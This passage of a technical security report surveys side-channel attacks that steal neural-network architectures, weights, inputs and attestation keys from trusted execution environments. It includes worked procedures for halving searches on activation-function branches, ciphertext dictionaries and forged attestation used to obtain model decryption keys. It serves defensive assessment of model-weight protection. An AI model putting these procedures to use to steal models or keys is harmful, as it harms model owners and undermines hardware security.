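In the paper's example, the functions f1, f2 and f3 indicate a convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across an image. The sequence f1, f5, f6, f7 indicates a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. If one function in the fully connected layer runs the blocks b1, b2, b3, b2, b3, b2, b3, b4, and b3 runs once for each output, the layer has three outputs.

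Despite the researchers' precautions, some steps covered several instructions or none. They reduced this noise by averaging 50 traces for each victim, using the page numbers to align them. They tested 100 randomly generated image-recognition networks in each of three software libraries.

| | Darknet | TensorFlow Lite | ONNX Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the architecture recovered | 97.3% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
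| Range across the 100 networks | 75.0–100% | 68.2–100% | 65.5–100% |
| Number of filters correct | 96% | 89% | 83% |
| Filter size correct | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| Max-pooling window size correct | 71% | 58% | 72% |

The averages are for parts of an architecture, so the attack did not necessarily recover 97.3% of the Darknet networks perfectly. It found the right number of layers every time. It was least reliable at recovering the window size in max-pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping only the largest value in each small area. An attacker could tolerate a few such errors, since trying the remaining possibilities is easier than guessing the whole architecture.

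The attack assumes the attacker knows which library and version the victim uses and has the exact program that runs in the enclave. This is realistic if the owner uses a standard open-source release. An owner who modifies the library and keeps the compiled program secret would deprive the attacker of the training data. Some of the analysis is manual, and the attacker has to repeat it for a new version, although similar code makes this easier.

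The researchers also assumed square images of known size. They built the random networks from 24 predefined layer combinations. The attack made only a few mistakes on LeNet and VGG-7, two established image networks outside those combinations. The researchers ran all the tests on a desktop processor, with one core reserved for the enclave and the clock speed fixed.

Even for these small networks, a Darknet trace contained about 4 million timings on average. At the 3.7 milliseconds per step that *TDXploit* achieved on TDX, one trace would take about four hours, and 50 would take more than eight days (own arithmetic). An attacker needs the architecture only once, so this much time may still be acceptable for a small model.

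To test one use for a recovered architecture, Park and colleagues used a substitute network with the victim model's architecture to create images with small changes meant to fool the victim. These images fooled LeNet in 57.8% of cases, compared with at most 34% for images made with other architectures. For VGG-7, the rates were 83.4% and at most 46.3%. The result matters to someone who wants to evade a model, such as a spam filter, but the test didn't measure how much knowing the architecture helps someone copy the model.

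Removing branches that depend on secrets would not reliably stop this attack, because the attacker identifies functions from long runs of timings. Park and colleagues recommend AEX-Notify instead, which requires a recent processor and a suitable routine inside the enclave. They found that most enclave development frameworks, including Gramine, Occlum and Open Enclave, did not yet support it.

### Weights from the branches inside an activation function

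Spielman and colleagues went further and recovered weights. They attacked the step after the matrix multiplication rather than the multiplication itself, which runs the same instructions whatever the weights are.

A neuron is one output of a layer. After the matrix multiplication sums the neuron's weighted inputs, the program adds a constant called the bias and passes the total through an activation function, which lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. Many activation functions use the exponential function, exp(x).

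A typical mathematical library calculates exp(x) by different methods for different ranges of x. The version in Intel's SGX library has 11 cases. If x exceeds about 88.72, the result is too large to store, and the function stops after 17 instructions. If x is too far below zero, it stops after 18. The cases in between need longer calculations. A host that counts the instructions therefore learns which range the neuron's total falls into.

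The range alone gives only a rough estimate of the total. But an attacker who can choose the inputs can adjust them until the total crosses from one range to the next. The boundaries are in the library's public code, so the attacker knows the total precisely at the crossing point.

Take a neuron with one input x, weight w and bias b, so that its total is wx + b. The SGX library has boundaries at 0.3466 and 1.0397. Suppose the true weight is 2 and the true bias is 0.1, and the attacker knows only that the total is positive for inputs between 0 and 1. To find the first crossing, the attacker keeps halving the range of possible inputs (own example, using the library's boundaries):

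| Input tried | Total (hidden from the attacker) | Range the host observes | Where the first crossing must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | Above 1.0397 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.3466 to 1.0397 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.3466 to 1.0397 | 0 to 0.125 |
| 0.0625 | 0.225 | Below 0.3466 | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 0.09375 | 0.2875 | Below 0.3466 | 0.09375 to 0.125 |

If the attacker continues, the search closes in on 0.1233. A second search finds that the total crosses 1.0397 at an input of 0.4699. This gives two equations:

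w × 0.1233 + b = 0.3466

w × 0.4699 + b = 1.0397

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w × 0.3466 = 0.6931, so w is 2. Putting that into the first equation gives b = 0.3466 − 0.2466 = 0.1. The attacker now has both parameters without ever having seen the neuron's output.

A neuron with 11 inputs has 11 weights and a bias, so the attacker needs 12 equations. For each equation, Spielman and colleagues set ten of the inputs to random values and searched over values of the eleventh. Before searching, they ran a calibration phase to find each weight's sign, since the library treats most positive and negative totals of the same size alike. They set one input to a large number, such as 1,000, and concluded that its weight was positive if the total became too large for the library and negative if it became too small.

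### What the attack recovered

The main victim was a network in an SGX enclave that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer has 1,200 parameters and 100 neurons that use exp(x) as the activation function. The attack recovered all 1,200 parameters. After calibration, it needed about 20 queries per parameter to bring the average error below 1%.

By the researchers' formula, that comes to 12 × 100 × 20, or 24,000 runs of the network, plus the calibration. A log in the paper's appendix shows 1,439 runs in 953 seconds. At that pace, 24,000 runs would take about four and a half hours (own arithmetic).

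After 20 halvings, the largest error was about 560 times the average. Ten more halvings reduced the average error by a factor of 20 and the largest by a factor of 30, and continuing to 55 made almost no further difference (this report's calculation from the paper's table). The researchers suspect rounding problems in neurons with very small weights. Solving three more equations per neuron than necessary reduced the largest error after 25 halvings by 28%.

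Spielman and colleagues compare their 20 queries with about 100 per parameter for the attack that Tramèr, Zhang, Juels and others published in 2016. Tramèr and colleagues used the probabilities in the model's answers to train a functional copy, which any customer of a service could attempt. Spielman and colleagues had to control the host, but they recovered the victim's own parameters without needing the model's answers. The older work also dealt with networks that sort inputs into categories, while the insurance network predicts a number.

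The attack does not extend easily to deeper layers. An attacker controls the inputs to the first layer directly, but the inputs to the second are the first layer's outputs. Once the attacker knows the first layer's weights, they can often work backwards to the input that would produce a desired output. However, the sigmoid, a common activation function, only produces values between 0 and 1. With ordinary weights, such small values can't push the next layer's total up to 88.72, so the attacker must use the boundaries near zero, where positive and negative totals look the same.

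The researchers encountered this problem in a second network, which multiplies two numbers and has sigmoid layers of four and eight neurons. They recovered the first layer completely. For one neuron in the second layer, they found 35 crossings for only five unknown parameters, but they couldn't solve for those parameters without knowing the signs.

An owner can also make the first layer harder to attack. The fast search depends on very large and very small inputs, which a service can reject or rescale. It also requires thousands of unusual queries, which a service could notice or limit. AEX-Notify would hide the exact instruction counts, but Spielman and colleagues point out that it leaves page faults visible, so it cannot fully prevent the attack.

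### Decision trees

At each node, a decision tree compares one feature of the input, such as a patient's age, with a threshold. It goes left or right depending on the result until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Banks use these trees to predict credit risk, and hospitals use them to support medical decisions. In a typical program each comparison is a conditional branch, so a host that sees which branches the program takes can follow the input's path through the tree.

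In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) used this to copy decision trees from Intel and AMD TEEs. In an invented example, the first node compares age with 40. The attacker sends two inputs that differ only in age, one with 20 and the other with 80. The program branches in different directions, which shows that the node tests age. The attacker then tries 50, 35, 42 and so on until they know the threshold as precisely as they want. Each run also reveals the decision at every other node on the path, which the attacker uses to narrow later searches.

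This takes far fewer queries than working from the answers alone. For a tree with L leaves and d features, and S halvings for each threshold, the number of queries grows in proportion to dL + LS, compared with L²dS for the 2016 attack by Tramèr and colleagues. With 100 leaves, ten features and ten halvings, these expressions give 2,000 and a million respectively (own arithmetic). Actual counts differ because the expressions describe only how the number of queries grows.

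Sander and colleagues compared the two methods on ten trees. Accuracy in the table is the share of training inputs for which the copy gives the same answer as the original.

| Tree | Nodes | Depth | Queries and accuracy, answers only | Queries and accuracy, TrEEStealer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 39 | 7 | 597 (81%) | 305 (100%) |
| Diabetes | 251 | 17 | 193 (54%) | 6,508 (100%) |
| Household appliances | 315 | 17 | 28,088 (100%) | 4,090 (100%) |
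| CT images | 469 | 32 | 145 (3%) | 20,632 (100%) |

TrEEStealer's copies matched the originals' answers on all ten trees. Whenever the older attack used fewer queries than TrEEStealer, it produced a worse copy, and on the CT images it reached the experiment's one-hour time limit. TrEEStealer's thresholds may still not be exact, because two slightly different thresholds can give the same answers for all the test inputs. The difference would rarely matter to a buyer of the stolen tree.

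On AMD's SEV-SNP, the attack combines single-stepping with performance counters, which are registers that count processor events. After each instruction, the host reads the counters to see whether the program took a branch. On SGX the host cannot use these counters, so Sander and colleagues replaced single-stepping with the processor's branch history, a record of recent jumps that the processor uses to predict the next ones. The record remains after the enclave stops. The host cannot read it directly but can reconstruct it by testing which histories cause wrong predictions.

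The branch history holds 194 jumps. With the mlpack library, code that runs after the tree accounts for 103 of them, and each level of the tree accounts for nine. This limits the attack on SGX to trees of about 11 levels. By this report's count, six of the ten test trees are deeper. Sander and colleagues expect that a known extension of the method would overcome this limit.

Whether a library is vulnerable depends on how the developer compiles it. Compilers can replace a branch with an instruction that selects one of two values, which leaves nothing to observe with this attack. The release version of OpenCV, an image-processing library, was vulnerable on AMD when the researchers built it with one common compiler but not with another. On SGX, only the slower debugging version was vulnerable. An owner could therefore be protected, or lose that protection after an update, without knowing it.

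Combining many trees and returning only their average or majority vote hinders attacks based on the model's answers, but the branches still reveal the features and thresholds of each tree. The attacker would then have to estimate the values in the leaves, which Sander and colleagues consider feasible but have not tested.

### Timing matrix multiplication

The attacks on activation functions and trees depend on programs that run different instructions for different data. Matrix multiplication runs the same instructions every time, but on some processors their speed depends on the values. Gongye, Fei and Wahl showed in 2020 that extremely small numbers, called subnormals, can slow floating-point calculations enough to reveal weights in some cases. Spielman and colleagues note that the 2020 team assumed precise timings for each layer and did not say whether the attack would work on real machine-learning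 libraries.

*THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) reports a different effect in AMX, a matrix-multiplication unit in Intel's recent server processors. AMX works faster when the numbers include zeros. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 clock cycles when none of the numbers were zero, 45,953 when half were and 38,747 when all were. A host that watches only pages and caches would miss this difference.

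The attacker, an ordinary user, sends inputs to a single-layer network and times the responses. Each input has 64 positions, which the attacker randomly fills with zeros and non-zero numbers. The attacker then sends a second input with the zeros and non-zeros swapped. A non-zero input slows the unit down only if it meets a non-zero weight, so the slower pattern probably has more non-zero numbers in positions where the weights are also non-zero.

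The attacker counts how often, over many pairs, each position was non-zero in the slower pattern. The weight at that position is probably zero if this happened about half the time, and not zero if it happened clearly more often. The success rate was 60% after five minutes, and after 50 minutes the attack had correctly classified all 64 weights. Intel confirmed the findings.

The attack reveals only whether each weight is zero. In a dense model almost no weights are exactly zero, so the attacker would learn very little. The attack would be more useful against a model whose owner has set many weights to zero to save computation, but the attacker would still not learn the values of the nonzero weights.

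The effect was also clearly measurable only when AMX had been idle between multiplications. Dizani and colleagues propose keeping AMX active at all times, which increased power use by 2.59% to 12.33%. A busy AI server would probably keep it active anyway.

*THOR* states that SGX does not prevent the attack, but reports no experiment inside an enclave. The claim is plausible because an enclave uses the same AMX unit as any other program. Single-stepping could strengthen the effect by adding a pause before each multiplication, though Dizani and colleagues did not test this.

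### Why small and branching models leak most

Each threshold in a decision tree has its own comparison and branch, so an input that passes through ten nodes reveals ten results, each about a single threshold. A neuron adds up all its weighted inputs before the program reaches a branch, so the branch reveals something only about the total. Each crossing therefore gives one equation involving all the neuron's parameters. The insurance network needed 12 equations per neuron, and a neuron with 4,096 inputs would need 4,097 (own arithmetic).

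Small models also tend to run on simpler software. Spielman and colleagues examined how several libraries compute four common activation functions. TensorFlow Microlite, which is built for small devices and fits easily into an enclave, leaked through three of the four at its default settings. In the full version of TensorFlow, the three most common functions did not leak. Large libraries use vector instructions, which apply the same operation to many numbers at once. A separate branch for each number would slow them down, so programmers avoid branches.

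This protection is a side effect, and a host can sometimes remove it. PyTorch, another widely used library, calculates the softmax activation function without leaking if a check at run time finds that the processor supports certain vector instructions. In an SGX enclave, this check usually goes through the host, which could make the program use older, leaky code by falsely reporting that the instructions are missing. For the sigmoid function, PyTorch used leaky code regardless of the processor.

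Language models are also harder to attack this way than the insurance network because of the inputs they accept. To find a crossing, the attacker has to vary an input in tiny steps, which is possible with the insurance network because it accepts any number. A chat service accepts only text, so the attacker can only choose among the fixed rows of the embedding table, usually without knowing the numbers in them. The halving search would therefore fail at its first step, even if the model's activation functions contained the same branches.

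## Reading patterns in encrypted memory

Page faults, cache timings and instruction counts reveal a value only when it changes what the program does, but encrypted memory can reveal more. On most server TEEs, the same value written to the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, so anyone who sees the ciphertext can tell when a value repeats. This is called the ciphertext side channel. Researchers have used it to make working copies of small neural networks and to steal the keys that processors use to prove they are running a TEE. Key theft is the greater danger to the owner of a large model.

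### Why servers encrypt memory this way

Strong encryption usually mixes a fresh number into every message, so the same text never encrypts to the same result twice. To do this for memory, the processor has to store a number for every block and fetch it for every read. *Obelix* explains that the first version of SGX could do this because it protected only a small amount of memory, and that the method does not scale to virtual machines with many gigabytes. Chaining, which makes each block's encryption depend on the block before it, would also hide repeats, but a processor has to be able to read any block without first decrypting its neighbours.

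Intel dropped the fresh numbers when it moved SGX from PCs to servers. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel made the change to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The change also removed SGX's protection against an attacker who puts old ciphertext back into memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel has discontinued the PC version, partly for performance reasons, and calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

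Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, give the server scheme as

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m

Here v is the value in a block of memory, c is its ciphertext and P is encryption with a secret key. The mask m depends only on the block's address. The symbol ⊕ (XOR) compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Real blocks are 16 bytes long, but three binary digits are enough to show the effect (own example, with an invented P):

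| Write | Value v | Mask m | v ⊕ m | After P | Ciphertext c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First write to address A | 011 | 101 | 110 | 001 | 100 |
| Second write to address A | 011 | 101 | 110 | 001 | 100 |
| Third write to address A | 010 | 101 | 111 | 010 | 111 |
| Write to address B | 011 | 110 | 101 | 000 | 110 |

An observer who sees only the last column can tell that the first two writes to address A stored the same value and the third stored a different one. The mask prevents comparisons between addresses, so the observer can't tell that B holds the value A held at first.

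### What a repeated ciphertext gives away

An attacker can sometimes learn a secret just from knowing that a value has repeated. AMD's safe version of its branching example, which multiplies 5 by each secret bit and adds the result to a total, still leaks in this way. Suppose the bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the program writes the total to memory after each step. The total starts at 0 and becomes 5, 5, 10 and 15. The ciphertext changes at each 1 and stays the same at the 0, which reveals the bits.

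*Obelix* points out that constant-time code, the standard defence against side channels, is particularly vulnerable to this attack. Such code writes a result at every step, whatever the secret is, and each write gives the observer another ciphertext to compare. AMD acknowledged the problem in a bulletin on *CIPHERLEAKS*, a 2021 USENIX Security paper that broke constant-time cryptography on SEV. AMD rated the severity as medium.

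Weights do not leak in the same way, because the program loads them into memory before the calculation and then only reads them, so there are no successive writes to compare. An attacker also can't guess them from their ciphertext, because a 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights and so has up to 2^128 possible contents (own arithmetic).

The program does keep writing intermediate results, which depend on both the weights and the input. Ordinary decimal numbers rarely repeat exactly, but Yuan and colleagues found that activation functions produce many repeats. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces every negative number with zero. If a neuron's total is −0.7 at one write and −3.1 at the next, both become zero and the ciphertext may stay the same. From the repeat, the attacker can infer that both totals were negative, but not what they were. With four-byte numbers, each block holds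 four values, and all four have to repeat for the ciphertext to repeat (own arithmetic).

### Turning repeats into a working copy

*HyperTheft* was the first attack to use this channel against a model's weights. Because the trace contains so little about each weight, Yuan and colleagues did not try to recover the victim's own values. They trained a neural network to read a trace and produce weights for a different, usually simpler model that does the same job. The attack has four stages:

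1. The attacker collects data of the same general type as the victim's, such as photographs or chest X-rays, and trains many small models on different tasks.
2. The attacker records a trace from each of these models, noting for every write whether it repeated the previous ciphertext at that address. Addresses without any repeats drop out.
3. A "hypernetwork", a network whose output is another network's weights, learns from these traces. It compresses each trace into 64 numbers and expands them into a full set of weights. Training continues until models with those weights perform the tasks well.
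4. The attacker records the victim and feeds its trace to the finished hypernetwork.

The last stage needs only one execution of the victim if the task is to predict a number or choose between two classes. For ten classes, it needs at least one execution per class and produces ten small models, each recognising one class. The attacker sends no queries and does not need to know the victim's architecture. Training the hypernetwork on a single consumer graphics card took 30 rounds of 15 minutes, or seven and a half hours in total (own arithmetic).

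Yuan and colleagues report accuracies of 77% to 97% across more than 8,000 generated sets of weights. Accuracy depended heavily on the task:

| Victim | Task | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Two handwritten digits | 94–98% | 84–91% |
| ResNet | Chest X-rays, two classes | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| ResNet | Small photographs, two classes | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| ResNet | Photographs, ten classes | 90–95% | 68–73% |
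| ResNet | The same, with 21 copies voting | 90–95% | 91–94% |
| Vision Transformer, attention layers only | Small photographs, two classes | 90–95% | 79–88% |

Random guessing would be right half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten. The ten-class result without voting falls below the paper's headline range, although a deeper copy reached 76–83%. All 21 copies in the vote came from the same recordings, so voting puts no extra load on the victim. The researchers also copied a network that predicts share prices, and the copy's error was almost as low as the original's.

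The hypernetwork was not trained on the test classes, so the traces must have supplied some information about the victim's task. But the researchers used a program-analysis tool to simulate the traces for every victim except the Vision Transformer, because their tool for recording individual writes did not work with the latest AMD firmware. They found that the two tools produced identical traces on the programs both could run, and the attack still performed well in a test that dropped 63 of every 64 writes. For the Vision Transformer, they assumed that only the attention layers were inside the TEE and that the rest of the model was public.

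Yuan and colleagues justify their approach partly by noting that one to five wrong weights among about ten million can make a model useless. That figure comes from sabotage experiments in which the attacker picks the most damaging weights. Small random errors would probably do less harm. A stronger reason for the approach is that the trace doesn't contain enough information to determine each weight.

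The copies may be most useful as a starting point for distillation. To match the victim's accuracy, an attacker who trained a copy only on the victim's answers needed at least 80% as many queries as the victim had training examples. Starting from *HyperTheft*'s weights reduced this to about 15%. The comparison assumes a service that returns only its final choice, without probabilities, which increases the number of queries ordinary distillation needs.

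### Recovering the inputs instead

In *CIPHERSTEAL*, a companion attack, Yuan, Liu and colleagues used the same kind of trace to recover the images and videos a network was processing. They tested 13 networks in more than 100 settings, and the success rate exceeded 90% in half of them. When they attacked a network during training, they recovered its training images and used them to train a copy that agreed with the original more than 98% of the time. This method produces a functional copy without analysing the weights, but only if the owner trains or fine-tunes the model on a machine the attacker controls.

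*CIPHERSTEAL* also makes the results of *HyperTheft* harder to interpret. If a trace reveals the input image, a hypernetwork could build a fairly good classifier for that kind of image from the image alone. The accuracy figures don't show how much of the copy's performance came from the victim's weights and how much from the input image.

Neither attack was tested on a generative language model, and *HyperTheft* would be hard to adapt to one. It makes a separate copy for each class, and a language model has one class for each token in its vocabulary, so gpt-oss-20b would need 201,088 copies (own arithmetic). The hypernetwork must also output every weight of the copy, which is manageable for five layers but not for billions of parameters. An attacker who only wants text from a language model can get it more easily by watching the tokenizer.

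### What Intel and AMD changed

Both attacks need to read the ciphertext. TDX already prevents host software from doing so by returning a fixed pattern instead. AMD left the ciphertext readable for longer. In its reply to Zhang and colleagues, the company says that Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of its Zen 5 processors, addresses the problem. With the feature enabled, the host reads a constant value instead of the ciphertext.

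The Linux kernel added support for this protection on Zen 5 processors in version 6.18, but Kalra, in *Commit 6c7c6205*, describes the setting as off by default. A model owner therefore has to make sure the host's operator has switched it on. On older AMD processors, the software inside the TEE must itself avoid repeats. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to a network's intermediate results before the program writes them to memory.

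These hardware changes stop software from reading the deterministic ciphertext, but the memory modules still store it and the memory bus still carries it.

### Interposers on the memory bus

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. It can record the traffic to and from the module, and some versions can also alter it. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues used bus snooping against SGX to record memory addresses, which travel unencrypted, and recovered access patterns from them. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, which made the attack seem practical only for well-funded laboratories.

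Three attacks published in 2025 brought the cost down sharply.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research teams | Georgia Tech, Purdue | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, used in newer servers |
| What the interposer does | Records ciphertext | Redirects memory accesses | Records ciphertext |
| TEEs attacked | SGX | SGX, SEV | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
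| Reported equipment cost | – | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |

Unlike the other two attacks, Battering RAM uses its interposer to manipulate the signals so that two addresses lead to the same physical memory. The attacker then uses one address to reach data that the processor protects at the other. According to Intel, this gives the attacker arbitrary read and write access to protected memory on SGX. KU Leuven warns that data-centre maintenance staff or a government agency could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. An attacker who could read any protected address on a machine running a model could presumably read the weights too, although the published accounts focus on other secrets.

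WireTap and TEE.fail observe memory traffic without altering it. Chuang and colleagues built the TEE.fail interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and connected it to an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. The interposer covers only one memory channel, while Intel servers need at least eight modules, or 16 channels, to run SGX or TDX. The researchers therefore changed the operating system so that the data they wanted landed on the channel they could see. They also emptied the caches to force the data onto the bus, and used a controlled channel to pause the program at the right moments. An attacker thus needs control of the host's software and a few minutes with the hardware, both of which a dishonest hosting company has.

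### From ciphertext to a signing key

A program that signs a message with the common ECDSA method picks a new secret number, k, for each signature. It processes k a few bits at a time and uses each group to choose an entry from a small table. With four-bit groups, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k takes 64 choices (own example).

Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table's entries. They then recorded the ciphertext of each chosen entry and looked it up, which gave them k one group at a time. Anyone who knows k can calculate the private signing key d from the finished signature:

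d = (s·k − z) / r

The numbers r and s make up the signature, and z is a digest of the signed message. The division uses the modular arithmetic of the signature scheme. One signing operation was enough to reveal an Intel attestation key.

The dictionary works because each choice has only a few possible outcomes. A weight has far too many possible values for this method, and a model has billions of weights, while a key has only a few hundred bits.

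The same method defeated AMD's Ciphertext Hiding. On a Zen 5 server with the feature available, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's constant-time signing code did not prevent the extraction.

### Why a stolen attestation key exposes the model

In Intel's attestation system, each machine has a Provisioning Certification Key, which an Intel enclave uses to certify the key that signs attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from a TDX machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then certify their own signing key and produce valid reports for software running outside any TEE.

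An attacker can turn such a report against the key-release procedure that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe:

1. The attacker copies the encrypted model files from ordinary storage.
2. The attacker writes a report claiming that the approved loading program is running in a genuine TEE, adds a temporary public key and signs it with the forged credentials.
3. The key management service finds the signature valid and returns the model's decryption key, encrypted with the attacker's public key.
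4. The attacker decrypts the files and has the exact weights and the architecture.

The attack takes the same amount of work for a model of any size. The attacker does not observe any matrix multiplications, and data-oblivious code inside the model offers no protection.

This sequence is an inference from the reference design, but Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the main step on another system. They showed that a malicious operator could extract configuration secrets from BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and uses TDX to protect its users from the operators of its machines. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, they used a non-production copy, the attack took about 15 minutes, and a forged report with nonsensical measurements still received Intel's highest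 trust rating.

The attacker may not need access to the data centre. If the key management service accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker can use a key from a server in their own workshop. A list of approved processors prevents this, but it doesn't stop a hosting company from attacking one of its own listed machines.

Protecting the attestation keys would not be enough either. On Secret Network, a blockchain system that runs private contracts in SGX, Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key directly from the enclave, without attacking attestation, and used it to obtain the master key for the entire network. A model's loading program also holds a temporary private key while it waits for the decryption key, so an attacker could in principle target the temporary key (own inference).

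*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and extracted the secret seed used to derive its attestation signing keys. Anyone with that seed should also be able to derive the keys for newer firmware versions.

### Borrowed GPU attestation

A model on a confidential GPU needs two attestations, one for the main processor's TEE and one for the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's attestation and combined it with a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. The checking software accepted the NVIDIA attestation as theirs, so they did not have to extract a key from a GPU.

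The researchers tested the forged processor report on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX. A notebook-hosting tool and a front end for a language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. If an owner released a model to such a machine, its operator could read the model from memory. The GPU's own proof was valid, but with the processor's report forged, it could not reliably show which computer the GPU belonged to.

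Intel's and KU Leuven's accounts of WireTap and Battering RAM cover only the TEEs on main processors, and describe no attack on GPU attestation.

### The vendors' replies

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing its 2021 paper on the design, which describes the limits on physical protection. It added that its server memory encryption does not protect against physical attackers who alter or replay data, and declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It recommended an integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but this mode does not stop a device that only reads memory traffic.

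Intel's announcement on *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and does not change the company's position. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in existing chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

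The vendors had documented these limits before the attacks appeared, but many of their customers had not understood them. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) counts more than a dozen organisations whose assurances about TEEs were confusing, misleading or false. It also quotes a security specialist named Moore, who was surprised that "physical access is somehow out of scope when it's the entire point".

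How well a TEE protects a model depends on whom the owner wants protection from. An owner who trusts a large cloud company to guard its buildings can still use a TEE against hacked host software or a rogue remote administrator. A TEE offers much less protection on a customer's premises, where the customer can open the server and fit an interposer. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have responded by checking a processor's location or accepting only individual processors known to be in secure buildings. Both measures require some of the trust in the operator that these projects had adopted TEEs to avoid.

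## Measuring power use and electromagnetic emissions

A chip uses more energy when more of its bits change, so its power draw reveals more about the weights in a matrix multiplication than page faults, cache timings or repeated ciphertexts, which reveal very little. The changing currents also produce electromagnetic emissions, which an attacker can record with a probe near the chip. Researchers have recovered thousands of weights from small GPUs this way, but they have not yet recovered the exact weights of a whole trained network of realistic depth.

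### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

Correlation power analysis is a technique for extracting encryption keys that researchers have adapted to neural networks. It relies on the way a processor adds up a neuron's weighted inputs, one step at a time:

s_j = s_{j−1} + w_j · x_j

Here w_j is the weight, x_j is the input and s_j is the running total after j steps. The processor keeps the total in a register, a small store inside the chip, and overwrites it at each step. Every bit that flips uses a little energy. An attacker who knows the input and the previous total can therefore predict how many bits any guessed weight would flip. The attack goes as follows:

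1. The attacker runs the model on many known inputs and records the power draw or the emissions each time.
2. For every possible value of the first weight, the attacker calculates how many bits would flip with each input.
3. The attacker compares each set of predictions with the measurements and keeps the value whose predictions match best.
4. The attacker uses this weight to calculate the new total, then repeats the comparison for the next weight. The same recordings serve for all the weights.

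As an invented example, suppose that the register starts at 0, the secret weight is 3 and the attacker is trying to work out whether it is 1, 3 or 5. Multiplying the weight by an input of 5 gives 15, or 1111 in binary, so four bits flip.

| Input | Measured signal | Flips if the weight is 1 | Flips if it is 3 | Flips if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
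| 5 | 9.2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 6.8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation with the signal | – | 0.35 | 0.996 | −0.04 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions and measurements rise and fall together perfectly, so the attacker chooses 3. Four inputs are enough here because the readings contain almost no noise. On a real chip, thousands of other circuits draw power at the same time, so the attacker may need millions of traces to average out their effect.

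### Why memory isolation doesn't help, and who can measure

Even inside a TEE, multiplier circuits operate on unencrypted numbers, and the current they draw depends on those numbers. A probe over the chip therefore picks up emissions that vary with the unencrypted data, whereas an interposer on the memory bus records only ciphertext.

None of the neural-network experiments in this section used a TEE, so their relevance to confidential GPUs is an inference from how the hardware works. A confidential GPU turns off measurement features that can help an attacker find the right moment in a trace, but the attacker could learn the timing on an identical GPU of their own.

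Most of these attacks require access to the hardware. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a review of physical attacks on neural networks, lists cloud providers and the users of edge devices as possible attackers. An edge device, such as a smart camera or a drone, runs the model itself instead of sending data to a data centre. The review gives the example of a hospital employee who fits a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. Every weight-recovery method in the review also requires the attacker to know the model's architecture or recover it first.

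For a time, some attackers could measure power use without a probe, because even ordinary user programs could read an Intel processor's energy use through an interface called RAPL. In *PLATYPUS*, Lipp, Kogler and colleagues used RAPL to recover a private encryption key from an SGX enclave within 100 minutes. Intel announced updates to the processor's microcode and the Linux driver in a security advisory, *2020.2 IPU* (2020).

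Restricting power readings to privileged software is not enough to protect a TEE, because the host is privileged. Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* lists an attack on SGX among the possible scenarios, and Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists another RAPL vulnerability with a 2024 identifier. Servers also report their energy use through a separate management channel, and those readings include the energy used by work inside TDX. Intel considers attacks through that channel out of scope for the generation of SGX and TDX it assessed in 2024.

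Software power meters threaten cryptographic keys more than model weights. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) point out in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that researchers have used software power readings to recover architectures, but that the resolution may be too low to recover weights.

### Weights from small GPUs

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) claims the first extraction of a neural network's parameters from a GPU through a physical side channel. The researchers attacked two NVIDIA boards for edge devices, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. They removed each board's heatsink, cooled the chip with an external fan and placed a probe between small components of the power supply. An oscilloscope recorded ten billion samples per second.

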